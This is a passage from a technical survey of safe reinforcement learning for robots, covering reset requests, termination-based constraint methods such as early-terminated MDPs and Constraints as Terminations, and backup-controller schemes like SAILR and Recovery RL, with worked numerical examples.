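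Because a simple count of resets would favour MEDAL, the paper defines intervention-efficiency as

$$\sum_{k} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return from a fresh start and $\pi_k$ is the policy after $k$ interventions. Lower is better, so a method scores well if its policy improves a lot with each visit from a person.

PAINT's advantage comes partly from extra information. It used reversibility labels, which Leave No Trace and reversibility-aware exploration did not, and on the tabletop task it also began with 1,000 examples of irreversible states. PAINT can work with few labels, though. In the maze, querying only the states the classifier was unsure about reduced the number of labels from about 3,000 to under 100, with similar success.

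Xie and colleagues also tried a trigger closer to the optimal abort rule, in which the agent requested a reset when the estimated value of continuing fell below a fixed threshold. This halved the number of interventions on the tabletop task, but the agent ended with much lower performance. A low value estimate can mean that the agent is stuck, but early in training it often means only that the agent hasn't yet learned what to do.

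### Forced resets and learned resets in CRONOS

Wu and colleagues compared ways to handle unrecoverable scenes in CRONOS, a simulated benchmark for fine-tuning large pre-trained robot models. It has 16 tasks of the form "put the object on the receptacle", four in each of four scenes, with 80 steps per task. Successive tasks share a scene, so an object that the robot knocks to the edge in one task is still there in the next.

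With a scene reset before every task, the models OpenVLA and SpatialVLA both reached 65% success. Their success rates fell to 37% and 25% with a reset every four tasks, and to 0% and 2% with a reset every 32 tasks. Success peaked after each reset, then decayed as objects scattered and left the robot's reach. From then until the next reset, every attempt received zero reward, which gave the policy nothing to learn from.

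Part of the loss came from the arm, because the models had learned from demonstrations that start in a standard pose. Returning the arm to that pose between tasks needs no person, and it raised SpatialVLA's success by 25 and 10 percentage points at the two longer intervals. With that correction in place, the researchers compared five strategies:

| Strategy | What it does | Result for SpatialVLA |
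|---|---|---|
| Periodic | Resets the scene every 2,560 steps | 14% success |
| Forced and periodic | Also resets between tasks if an object is off the table or out of reach | 64% success |
| Forced only | Resets only in those cases | Improved throughout training |
| Learned reset | Adds to periodic resets a task of putting the object back on the table | No better than periodic |
| Perturbation policy | Also practises moving the object to the other receptacle | Learned none of the tasks |

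Both forced-reset strategies still outperformed the others when every strategy was limited to 1,000 resets, so their advantage did not come just from using more resets. Wu and colleagues explain that putting an object back is as hard to learn as the original task, and that the robot can push the object off the table while practising. Once the object is on the floor, the robot cannot learn any way to retrieve it.

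But the comparison doesn't test all of Leave No Trace. The learned-reset strategy had no early aborts and no hard reset after a failed return, so only periodic resets could get it out of an irreversible state. The forced strategies also had an unusually good detector, a script that reads exact object positions from the simulator. A real robot would need something like PAINT's classifier, which makes errors.

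Requesting resets too readily also hurts performance, because the agent misses the practice that untidy scenes provide. In test scenes with overlapping objects, SpatialVLA succeeded 64.3% of the time after training with a reset every four tasks, compared with 55.2% after training with a reset before every task.

### Stuck in a reversible state

An agent can also get stuck in a state it could escape. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, removed resets from simulated tasks in which the robot can always get back to a useful state. One algorithm, learning to make a humanoid stand up, still spent long periods near a single poor position. An agent that requests resets only in irreversible states would never have requested one there, even if it could identify those states perfectly. *FLARE* (2026) makes a related distinction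 for robot arms. The robot retries if only its own pose is unusual, but uses a separate reset skill to fix problems the task policy can't, such as a toppled object.

If the reset is treated as one more action, an agent can in principle learn when to reset without a separate detector. Wan and colleagues tried this with standard algorithms, and in some cases the agents barely matched, or fell below, what a random policy earns when fixed rules decide the resets. This is a practical argument for using a separate detector.

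The detector could check for a lack of progress instead of irreversibility. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of the state each action will lead to. It adds up how far recent gains in value fall short of an expected rate, and intervenes when the shortfall persists. A single low value isn't enough to trigger an intervention, because a robot inserting a plug normally passes through low-value states while it makes contact and lines up the parts. This rule would stop the robot that keeps pushing at a jammed door, whereas Leave No Trace lets it continue.

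When the rule triggers, a recovery policy steers the robot towards a promising state from earlier attempts, and a person handles what remains. On five tasks with a real robot arm, people controlled 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% under a standard method with human corrections, and average success was 88%, compared with 81%. Adding a failure predictor to the standard method reduced human control only to 24.6%, with 77% success. In these tasks, much of the human effort apparently went into attempts that were making no progress but were not dangerous.

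### Keeping a return possible

The reach-avoid filter in *Back to Base* acts before the agent gets stuck. Begzadić and colleagues compute a value $V(x,t)$ for each physical state $x$ and time $t$. It is at least 0 exactly where the machine can still be sure of getting back to the target region safely by the deadline. The filter changes the policy's proposal only as much as it must to satisfy

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \geq -\alpha V$$

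under the worst disturbance, where in the simplest case $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $V$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 2, the margin may shrink by at most 1 per second. As $V$ approaches 0, the permitted rate does too, so the margin never becomes negative. When there is plenty of margin, the filter leaves the policy alone. As the deadline approaches, the states with a non-negative value close in on the target region, so the filter brings the machine home even if the policy never tries to return.

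The test was to swing up a pole on a cart. The cart had to stay on the middle part of its track, and a forbidden range of angles meant the pole could swing up in only one direction. After 15 seconds, the cart had to be back in a small region, nearly at rest. Without a filter, 99.4% of training trajectories were unsafe. A filter that only avoided danger cut this to 0.56% but left the cart far from the target region. The reach-avoid filter cut it to 0.07%, and to 0% when each episode began where the last one had ended, with no outside resets.

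Over the first 10 seconds, the filtered agent earned about as much reward as the unfiltered agent. The comparison leaves out the last five seconds, when the filtered agent has to give up reward to return home. Computing $V$ exactly is practical for the cart's four state variables but not for a robot with a camera.

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) train a model to make the prediction instead. The model simulates the policy's next few actions, and a recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk of a failure needing human help is too high. This cut episodes with such failures by an average of 43.6% in simulation, and cut failures on a real arm by 73.1%. To give the model examples, an operator had to deliberately steer the real robot into failures for 10 to 20 minutes per task. On the simulated task with a fragile object, about 3,400 episodes still ended in failure over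 a million steps, so even an agent with good prevention will sometimes need rescue.

### The abort payoff before and after an accident

Preventive aborts and requests for rescue have different payoffs. Suppose a robot is about to reach for a mug at the edge of a table. Backing away and starting again is worth 9. The reach succeeds with probability 0.8, and success is worth 12, including later attempts. Otherwise the mug falls to the floor, where the robot can't get it, and staying stuck is worth 0. Calling a person carries a penalty of 6 and leads to a fresh start worth 10, so $G$ after the fall is 4.

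Before the fall, reaching is worth $0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 4 = 10.4$, against 9 for backing away, so a modest error in any of these numbers could reverse the decision. After the fall, the continuation value is 0, so requesting a reset is right whenever its value is positive. The agent therefore needs a much less accurate estimate of $G$ to request a reset late than to abort early. But the possibility of a reset also makes reaching more attractive, since reaching would be worth only 9.6 without it.

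Now replace the mug with a glass that costs 14 if it breaks. The designer can charge the 14 when the glass breaks or add it to the cost of calling a person:

| Object and charge | $G$ after the fall | Does the robot ask? | Value of reaching | Choice at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, no damage | 4 | Yes | 10.4 | Reach |
| Glass, charged when it breaks | 4 | Yes | 7.6 | Back away |
| Glass, charged when the robot asks | −10 | No | 9.6 | Reach |

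In the last row, the robot takes the risk, breaks the glass and never requests a reset, because it receives no penalty for staying stuck. The damage is the same whether or not the robot asks, so the penalty for it should be applied on the transition into the irreversible state, not in the abort payoff.

In PAINT, the robot does not stay silent, because a classifier triggers the reset request however large the penalty for asking. But PAINT gives every accident the same value, a weakness that Eysenbach and colleagues also acknowledged in their own method. If that value is 0, the robot reaches for the glass, and any value low enough to prevent this (below −3 in this example) also stops it from reaching for the mug.

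The penalty for a reset can affect learning as well as the final decision. Wan and colleagues studied tasks where fixed rules triggered resets, each with an initial penalty of 10. They found that a higher penalty reduced the number of resets and sometimes increased the overall reward. The best penalty for training may therefore differ from one that reflects the real burden of a rescue.

A robot can also need fewer human rescues over time if it learns from them. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to check a real robot's camera images and judge whether the scene is still workable. If it isn't, a learned recovery policy tries to repair it, and a person steps in only if that fails or no suitable skill exists. The recovery policy is then trained on the person's demonstration of the repair. Enabling the recovery skills raised average success across four tasks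 from 77.5% to 87.5%. In one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. The sample is small, so the final takeover rate is uncertain. If the true rate were 35%, about one round in twenty would still have no takeovers.

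## Ending the episode when a constraint is broken

A fixed rule can also end an episode, without an abort action ⊥ or a learned detector. In termination-based safe reinforcement learning, the rule stops the episode when the agent breaks a limit, and the agent learns to avoid triggering it. As with an abort action, the agent enters an absorbing state and receives a payoff on entering it. But here the designer sets the payoff to deter the agent, and it need not reflect the value of any fallback.

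### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, has a cost function $c(s,a)$ alongside the reward and a limit $C$ on the total cost. The cost might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. The best policy solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\right] \le C$$

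The limit applies to the average over episodes. A delivery robot with a limit of one collision per errand may have five on one errand if it has none on the next four.

The Lagrangian method, a common way to solve a CMDP, subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward for each unit of cost. It adjusts $\lambda$ during training, as with the multiplier for rationing calls for help. The agent may break the limit many times before $\lambda$ settles.

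Some episodes can also exceed a limit that holds on average. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) tested two standard CMDP methods on balancing a double pendulum. Both kept the average cost within the limit, but costs were high from some starting positions and low from others. For a task such as landing a plane, the designer would want the limit to hold in every episode, which is a much stronger requirement.

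### The early-terminated process

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turn a CMDP into an ordinary MDP that stops when the agent exceeds the limit. They make three changes:

1. The state gains a variable $b_t = c_1 + \cdots + c_t$, the cost so far in the episode.
2. Once $b_t$ exceeds $C$, the agent moves to an absorbing state $s_e$.
3. The agent then receives a termination reward $r_e$, which the designer chooses.

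If any cost at all breaks the limit, as in a maze where the agent must never touch lava, the agent doesn't need $b_t$.

Sun and colleagues prove that if $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy in the new process is also the best policy for the CMDP. A policy that stays within the limit never triggers the rule, so it earns the same return in both processes. A policy that breaks the limit at step $h$ earns its rewards up to $h$ plus $r_e$. The best value in the new process is therefore

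$$\max\left(\text{best return within the limit},\;\; \max_{\pi \text{ breaks the limit}} \left[\sum_{t=1}^{h} r_t + r_e\right]\right)$$

and lowering $r_e$ far enough makes the first term larger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 32 steps, a policy that breaks the limit collects at most 32 before it is stopped, so any $r_e$ below −32 will do, provided some policy can stay within the limit.

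Early termination should also speed up learning, because the agent no longer explores places it must never enter. Sun and colleagues measure this by regret, the total reward an algorithm gives up while learning compared with following the best policy from the outset. They consider a set $S_c$ of forbidden states that the agent can't leave once inside. In the worst case, regret in a deterministic MDP grows in proportion to the number of states. Early termination replaces all the forbidden states with a single absorbing state, so the worst-case regret without it is larger by a factor of at least

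$$\frac{|S|}{|S| - |S_c| + 1}$$

With 100 states, the ratio is $100/61$, or about 1.64, when 40 are forbidden, and $100/11$, or about 9.1, when 90 are forbidden. This does not include the further saving from shorter episodes.

But the two bounds come from different problems. The lower bound for the CMDP relies on an example where the limit is so loose that every policy satisfies it, while the upper bound for the early-terminated process assumes that the forbidden states are excluded. The ratio compares worst cases, so it doesn't imply that early termination would cut regret by a factor of 1.64 in any particular maze with 40 forbidden cells.

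### When outcomes are random

Sun and colleagues state their result for deterministic dynamics, and it can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose a hospital robot can deliver a parcel by a short route through a busy ward or a long route around it, and is allowed an average of at most one collision per errand. The short route has a return of 10, but one time in ten the robot gets wedged between trolleys and collides five times on the way. That averages 0.5 collisions per errand, which is within the limit. The long route has no collisions but a return of only 6, so the best policy for the CMDP always takes the short route.

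The early-terminated process stops the robot at its second collision, before it can deliver. The short route then has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times r_e$, which is less than the long route's 6 if $r_e$ is below −30. A robot trained with such an $r_e$ takes the long route and earns 4 less per errand than the CMDP's best policy. The cut-off is stricter than a limit on the average because it applies to each errand separately, and lowering $r_e$ moves the robot further from the intended policy.

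Some limits on an average have no matching $r_e$. With a limit of 0.3 collisions per errand, the best policy takes the short route 60% of the time, for an average return of 8.4. But an agent in the early-terminated process always takes the short route if $r_e$ is above −30 and never does if it is below. At exactly −30, every mixture of routes is equally good, including taking the short route every time. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, construct a similar case and conclude that a penalty alone is poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk.

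For tasks that allow no risk, they prove a more precise version of the claim. If the dynamics are deterministic and failure follows within a bounded time once it becomes unavoidable, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe and also the best of the safe policies. This penalty may need to be very large because it grows in proportion to $\gamma^{-T_f}$, where $T_f$ is the longest possible delay between failure becoming unavoidable and failure occurring. At a discount factor of 0.9, a delay of 10 steps multiplies the penalty by about 3, and a delay of 100 steps by about 38,000. It therefore helps to end the episode at the earliest event that makes failure certain. For example, ending it when a robot goes over a ledge requires a much smaller penalty than ending it when the robot hits the ground.

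If every useful action carries some risk, a very low $r_e$ can stop the agent from doing anything. Suppose the long route also goes wrong one time in a hundred, and the robot can stand still for the whole episode with a return of 0. The long route's expected return is $0.99 \times 6 + 0.01 \times r_e$, which is negative if $r_e$ is below −594. With an $r_e$ of −1,000, the robot never leaves the depot. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect penalties to harm performance when noise means that no region is certain to be safe.

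A designer who wants the limit to hold in every episode can use termination or a similar penalty even when outcomes are random. Sootla and colleagues keep the remaining cost budget in the state and replace the task reward with a fixed penalty once the agent has used up the budget. They prove that a policy with a finite value under an infinite penalty breaks the limit with probability zero. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which uses the same argument for language-model reasoning, adds that if no policy can meet the limit, every policy incurs the infinite penalty, so the guarantee applies to none of them.

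In practice the penalty has to be finite, and a larger one isn't always better. On the double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues got fewer episodes over the limit as they raised the penalty from 0 to 100, but more at 10,000 and 100,000, probably for numerical reasons. When they hid the remaining budget from the agent, it left much of the budget unused and did much worse at the task, because it couldn't tell a state with plenty of budget left from the same state with almost none.

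### Too few states to learn from

Early termination also limits what the agent can learn. In a maze where touching lava ends the episode, an untrained agent that moves at random rarely gets far from the start. It therefore collects little data about the rest of the maze, including the route to the goal. Sun and colleagues call this limited state visitation.

Their remedy is a context model, a small recurrent network that summarises the agent's last few states, actions and rewards for both the policy and the value estimate. They borrowed it from meta-learning, where such summaries help an agent adapt to new tasks, and they treat each starting position as a separate task. The maze state already contains everything the agent needs to decide, so they attribute the benefit to better generalisation rather than memory. The context model helped most when every episode began at the same point, the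 setting in which the agent sees the fewest states.

With the context model, early termination solved an easy maze in 10 of 10 runs and a hard one in 8 of 10. None of the three comparison algorithms solved the easy maze more than 4 times or the hard one more than twice. Sun and colleagues also tested three navigation tasks with budgets for collisions or similar costs, such as 25 per episode. They set the budget to zero instead of tracking it, and ended the episode at the first cost. This gave the highest final reward of the methods compared, with low cost. On a car-navigation task, it also did better than giving the agent its remaining budget and time.

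These results support early termination as a training method more than they support the theorem. Setting the budget to zero changes the original problem, and Sun and colleagues give an example where this fails. An agent that starts inside a ring of forbidden cells and may cross the ring once never learns what to do outside if it is stopped at the first crossing. They also found that a lower $r_e$ led to more cautious policies with slightly less reward, although in theory any sufficiently low value gives the same best policy. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports a more extreme case in a grid with water, where penalties for early failures made the agent so cautious that it avoided the water but never completed the task.

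Ending the episode early can still help when the constraint doesn't change the best policy. A simulated walker trained to move fast does best by staying upright, whether or not falling is forbidden. Yet on three walking and hopping tasks, neither the plain algorithm nor the one with a context model learned to move properly unless falling ended the episode. Without that rule, the agents had to learn about a huge range of positions on the ground that a good policy never visits.

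### Emergency stops based on an expert's states

A designer can build the stopping rule from recordings of an expert instead of writing it by hand. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) does this using only the states the expert visited, so a video may be enough. The states the expert tends to visit form the support set, and the episode ends with no further reward as soon as the agent leaves it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so losing all future reward is the worst possible outcome and no extra penalty is needed.

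If the support set contains every state the expert could visit, the best policy under the rule performs at least as well as the expert in the full environment. The expert itself never triggers the rule, so its return is the same with and without it. If the designer also removes some states that the expert rarely visits, the guarantee weakens gradually. Let $h(s)$ be the probability that the expert visits $s$ at least once in an episode, and let these probabilities add up to at most $\xi$ over the removed states. Then

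$$J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \xi H$$

where $J$ is the expected return over an episode of $H$ steps and $\hat{\pi}$ is the best policy under the rule. The expert would trigger the rule with probability at most $\xi$, and each time it would lose at most $H$. With 100 steps and a $\xi$ of 0.02, the loss is at most 2 points out of a possible 100.

This guarantee holds under random dynamics, unlike the result for the early-terminated process, but it only compares the agent with the expert, not with the best possible policy. If a much better route runs through states the expert never visited, the rule blocks it.

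The theoretical bound also requires far more demonstrations than the method seems to need. With 16 states, it would take about 74,000 demonstrations to keep the extra loss from estimation errors below $0.1H$ with 95% confidence. In a grid of slippery ice with holes, Ainsworth and colleagues built very good stopping rules from as few as 10 demonstrations. Removing half of the states in that grid had little effect on the final policy and made learning much faster. Removing too many states cut off the route to the goal.

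For continuous control, the constraints were a minimum and a maximum for each state variable, based on the runs of a trained policy. In ordinary training on the simulated cheetah task, the cheetah often learned to flip onto its back and scoot along. The limits ended those episodes at once, and the agents learned faster and ended up running better. Similarly, an agent balancing a pendulum stopped wasting time spinning it as fast as possible.

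A support set can't detect a lack of progress. An agent that stays at the start for the whole episode never leaves the set, because the expert started there too. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, using a separate set for each time step or ending the episode when the agent visits a state more often than the expert did. Either rule would also catch the robot that keeps pushing at a jammed door.

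### Termination with a probability

Early termination becomes impractical when a robot has dozens of limits, because an untrained robot breaks at least one of them all the time. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, instead end the agent's future reward with a probability that grows with the size of the violation:

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max} \, \text{clip}\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

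Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a moving average of the largest recent violation of that limit. Their ratio has no units, so torque and speed violations can be compared. The designer chooses $p_i^{\max}$, the highest termination probability that limit $i$ can cause. Because the formula takes the largest value over all limits, several small violations at once don't add up to near-certain termination.

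The training program multiplies the current reward and the value of the next state by $1-\delta$. In expectation, this has the same effect as ending the episode with probability $\delta$, just as a discount factor can stand for a survival probability. The simulation keeps running, so the robot can learn how to recover.

For example, suppose a motor has a torque limit of 3 newton-metres, the robot applies 4, the largest recent violation is 2, and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25. Then $\delta$ is $0.25 \times 1/2 = 0.125$, and the robot loses an eighth of its future reward. After ten such steps in a row, only 26% of the future reward is left. The loss is proportional to the reward the robot could still get, so a skilled robot loses more than a beginner for the same violation.

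Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 for hard limits, such as the knees hitting the ground. For soft limits, such as torque, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which uses the method to train an agent to capture tumbling objects, explains that a soft limit lets the agent discover how to satisfy it.

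They trained Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, in simulation with more than 60 constraint terms. On flat ground, their method earned an average reward of 682.9 and broke the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A competing constrained algorithm earned 593.2 and broke the limit 8% of the time. An imitation of Sun and colleagues' method, which ended future reward at any violation, scored 0, as did a version that treated every limit as hard. Neither got enough feedback to learn anything. The imitation left out the context model, so it didn't test Sun and colleagues' complete method.

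They then ran the policies on the physical robot, with 40 attempts per obstacle for each method. The next table gives success rates, with the share of time over the torque limit in brackets. In the first row, rules about walking style, such as keeping the body level, apply on all terrain, not just flat ground. In the second, the reward function rewards the robot for following speed commands. In the third, following those commands is a constraint.

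| Method | Stairs from the front | Stairs sideways | Slope | High platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style rules always on | 50% (2.5%) | 40% (4.8%) | 30% (2.0%) | 17.5% (5.4%) |
| Task as reward | 100% (0.08%) | 42.5% (0.3%) | 97.5% (0.3%) | 77.5% (1.1%) |
| Task as constraint | 97.5% (0.5%) | 85% (1.8%) | 95% (1.2%) | 85% (3.4%) |

On the sideways stairs, the robot trained with the task as a reward often did not try to climb. It had no abort action, but it had learned that attempting those stairs was likely to reduce its future reward. Its violation rate there may be low partly because it made fewer attempts. The robot that lost reward for ignoring a command climbed twice as often and broke the torque limit more often.

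### What the later versions change

Multiplying rewards by $1-\delta$ works only if they are not negative. Suppose jerky movement carries a penalty of 2. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the penalty shrinks to 1, and if $\delta$ is 1, it disappears, so the robot is penalized less for jerkiness when it breaks a limit. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) therefore replace every such penalty with a bounded positive reward for good behaviour. Their simulated four-legged robot with an arm broke no hard limits under lunar gravity. It exceeded its soft limits for as little as a tenth of the time that a robot trained without constraints did.

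In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) object that Constraints as Terminations gives no warning before a violation. Their method, DeCap, starts raising the termination probability at 70% of the limit. For an arm joint with a torque limit of 4 newton-metres, the probability is 0.375 at 3.4 newton-metres. In simulation, a humanoid's upper-body commands changed at a rate of 1.63 with Constraints as Terminations and 0.65 with DeCap. A version of DeCap without the early warning reduced the rate to 0.83, so the warning accounts for less than a fifth of the improvement. The full method also worked on a physical robot on grass, gravel and slopes.

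Neither of these changes determines what the agent is optimising. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) show that this kind of termination corresponds to a limit on the probability of being stopped before a random time, not to a limit on expected total cost. In their experiments, a violation of size $c$ leaves a fraction $e^{-\lambda c}$ of the future reward, with $\lambda$ rising to 0.2 in their walking tasks. If two policies each have a one-in-ten chance of a single violation, of size 30 under one and 3,000 under the other, their expected costs are 3 and 300. At $\lambda = 0.2$, both keep about 90% of their future reward on average, because either violation removes nearly all of it. Making a violation this large even larger therefore has almost no effect on the agent's return.

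They also prove that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to rewarding the agent for survival. The same bias makes some imitation learners prolong their episodes, but here it is useful because survival means staying within the limits.

The method works well when each violation signals that something is going wrong at that moment. On a simulated human with 90 muscles, it produced a gait about as realistic as a specialised method's (62.9% agreement with human data, against 64.6%), and it reached its best result after 21 million steps instead of 90 million. It works less well when the constraint is a budget. On a benchmark task where a car has to press buttons, one version either exceeded the budget or earned very little reward.

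### What the agent can do after training

The stopping rule usually applies only during training. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that a policy trained with emergency stops can run unchanged in the full environment, where nothing stops it. By then the agent has learned to avoid certain states and actions, but it has no abort action or fallback to trigger. Milosevic and colleagues add that their method discourages bad actions but does not prohibit them, and they recommend a separate safety mechanism where a designer needs a guarantee.

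An agent that has learned to avoid danger can look as if it is abstaining, as on the sideways stairs, but refusing to move doesn't call for help. Suppose the hospital robot was trained with an $r_e$ of −100, and building work has narrowed the long route so that it, like the short one, goes wrong one time in ten. The long route is now worth $0.9 \times 6 - 10 = -4.6$ and the short one $9 - 10 = -1$, so the robot does best to stand still, and the parcel stays at the depot. If the robot had an abort action that sent for a porter, with a payoff of 2, it would take that action and the parcel would arrive.

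Adding that action after training isn't enough, because $r_e$ is set as a deterrent and exaggerates the harm of being stopped. If the actual harm is 20, the short route is worth $9 - 2 = 7$, and the robot should make the delivery itself. With $r_e = -100$, it would call the porter every time.

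## Switching to a backup controller

An abort can immediately hand control to a backup policy, a controller that the designer assumes is safe, instead of leading to a reset or a call to a person. For example, a braking routine can stop a robot that is about to hit a wall. The backup only has to avoid failure, so it needn't be able to do the task or return the robot to its starting position. The designer has to decide when to switch to the backup and what the task policy should learn from the steps the backup controlled.

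### Comparing an action with the backup's own choice

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduced SAILR, which uses a backup policy $\mu$ to protect an agent during training and aims for a task policy that is safe without the backup afterwards. Failure is an absorbing state with no further reward, such as a two-legged robot lying on the ground, and ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. SAILR relies on an estimate $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ of the discounted probability of failure if the agent takes $a$ in state $s$ and the backup controls every later step. Training works as follows:

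1. The task policy proposes an action $a$.
2. The program computes how much riskier $a$ is than the backup's own choice, $\bar{A}(s,a) = \bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu)$.
3. If $\bar{A}(s,a)$ is at most a threshold $\eta$, the agent executes $a$ and the attempt continues.
4. If it is above $\eta$, the backup acts instead. In the learner's record, the proposed action earns −1 and leads to an absorbing state.
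5. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the task policy from these records.

The learner therefore trains in a surrogate process that differs from the real one only at the blocked actions. The real robot may run safely for a long time under the backup, but those steps are never recorded. Like the termination reward in an early-terminated process, the −1 serves as a deterrent rather than an estimate of the backup's value.

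### What the two guarantees promise

Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the finished policy $\hat{\pi}$ when it runs without the backup. Let $P$ be the probability that some comparison policy $\pi^*$ would trigger a switch, with later switches discounted. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error, meaning how far its return falls short of the best possible in the surrogate process. Then

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat{\pi}} \le \frac{2P}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{risk}(\hat{\pi}) \le \text{risk}(\mu) + \varepsilon$$

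The first bound comes from scoring the comparison policy in the surrogate process. If the policy switches there, it incurs the penalty of 1 and loses all later reward, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so its total loss is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$. The learned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best score in that process, so it can't do worse than the comparison policy by more than this loss plus $\varepsilon$.

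Suppose the comparison policy proposes a blocked action on one step in 1,000. Then $P = 0.001/(1 - 0.999\gamma)$, and the bound, leaving out $\varepsilon$, grows quickly with the discount factor:

| $\gamma$ | $P$ | Bound on lost return | Highest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0099 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 18 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At a discount factor of 0.999, even a policy that earns nothing would satisfy the bound. The bound grows with the discount factor because each switch can forfeit more future reward and because switches far in the future count for more. The actual loss may be much smaller. If every blocked action has a permitted substitute that earns 0.5 less and leads to the same next state, using the substitutes loses $0.0005/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.5 at this discount factor.

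The second bound uses $\varepsilon$, an amount of reward, as a probability. The best policy in the surrogate process never triggers a switch, and each switch lowers the return by at least 1, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best triggers one with probability at most $\varepsilon$. At a discount factor of 0.99, though, a shortfall of just 1% of the highest possible return makes $\varepsilon$ equal to 1, so the bound doesn't limit the risk. With a penalty of 100 instead of 1, the same error would add at most one percentage point to the risk, but the first bound would roughly double. Wagener and colleagues also warn that very large penalties can destabilise learning.

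The second bound also assumes that the threshold $\eta$ is 0 and that the risk estimates are exact or suitably cautious. Otherwise the risk bound gains a term $(\sigma + \eta)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\sigma$ measures how far the estimates fall short of that condition. One of the paper's experiments used an $\eta$ of 0.08 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, which makes this term at least 8. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at these settings, and the evidence for SAILR's safety comes largely from its performance in experiments.

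### SAILR in simulation

The first test rewarded a simulated point robot for speeding around a circle but required it to stay in a region narrower than the circle. The backup controller braked the robot. One version of SAILR estimated risk with a neural network, another with an accurate model of the robot, and a third with a model that used half the robot's true mass. All three did better than constrained reinforcement-learning methods on return, safety after training and violations during training.

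In the second test, a simulated cheetah had to run forward while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the constrained methods, and its return after training was comparable to that of one such method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO). Two versions of SAILR used a backup that planned 16 steps ahead, and their policies stayed safe without it. A third version used a simple rule that predicted the height one step ahead. This version had no violations during training, but its policy was consistently unsafe without the backup.

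Wagener and colleagues suggest that the simple rule blocked every action in some states, which can make entering such a state worthwhile. For example, suppose that entering gives a reward of 1, the forced switch one step later gives −1, and staying away gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering has a return of $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, so the agent learns to enter the state and rely on the backup, and it fails every time if the backup is removed.

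The comparison in step 2 prevents this when the backup chooses from the same actions as the agent. The least risky action can't be riskier than the backup's choice, so at least one action is always permitted. A backup with extra powers, such as a kill switch that cuts the motors, may be safer than anything the agent can do. The guarantee then also depends on assuming that the agent always has a permitted action.

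### Absolute and relative thresholds

Other methods switch when the risk exceeds an absolute limit, regardless of what the backup could achieve. Leave No Trace sets such a limit on reset value. The next table compares an absolute limit of 0.3 with a relative limit of 0.05 for a delivery robot whose backup applies the brakes. On the icy ramp, the robot has already begun to slide and every action is dangerous.

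| State and proposed action | Risk after the action | Risk if the backup acts | Absolute limit | Relative limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, cut a corner | 0.20 | 0.01 | Allow | Switch |
| Icy ramp, steer towards the rail | 0.55 | 0.60 | Switch | Allow |
| Icy ramp, keep straight | 0.62 | 0.60 | Switch | Allow |
| Icy ramp, accelerate | 0.90 | 0.60 | Switch | Switch |

On the ramp, the absolute rule applies the brakes even when steering would be safer, while the relative rule rejects an action only if it makes the situation much worse. On the dry floor, the relative rule is stricter because braking is much safer than cutting the corner.

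A relative limit above 0 lets risk build up. An agent could add 0.05 to its risk at each of ten steps and reach about 0.5 without triggering a switch, because each comparison is with the backup's risk from the current state. An absolute limit of 0.3 would have stopped the agent earlier. The safety bound divides $\eta$ by $1-\gamma$ to account for this buildup.

The best-known absolute rule for calling a learned backup is in *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020). A recovery policy takes over when the estimated probability of a future violation exceeds a limit. It steers the robot to a nearby safe state, which is usually quicker than a full reset, and the task policy then resumes. The risk estimate and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded examples of violations, so the robot starts with some information about what to avoid. The ratio of task successes to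 violations was 2 to 20 times higher than that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times higher on a physical surgical robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles.

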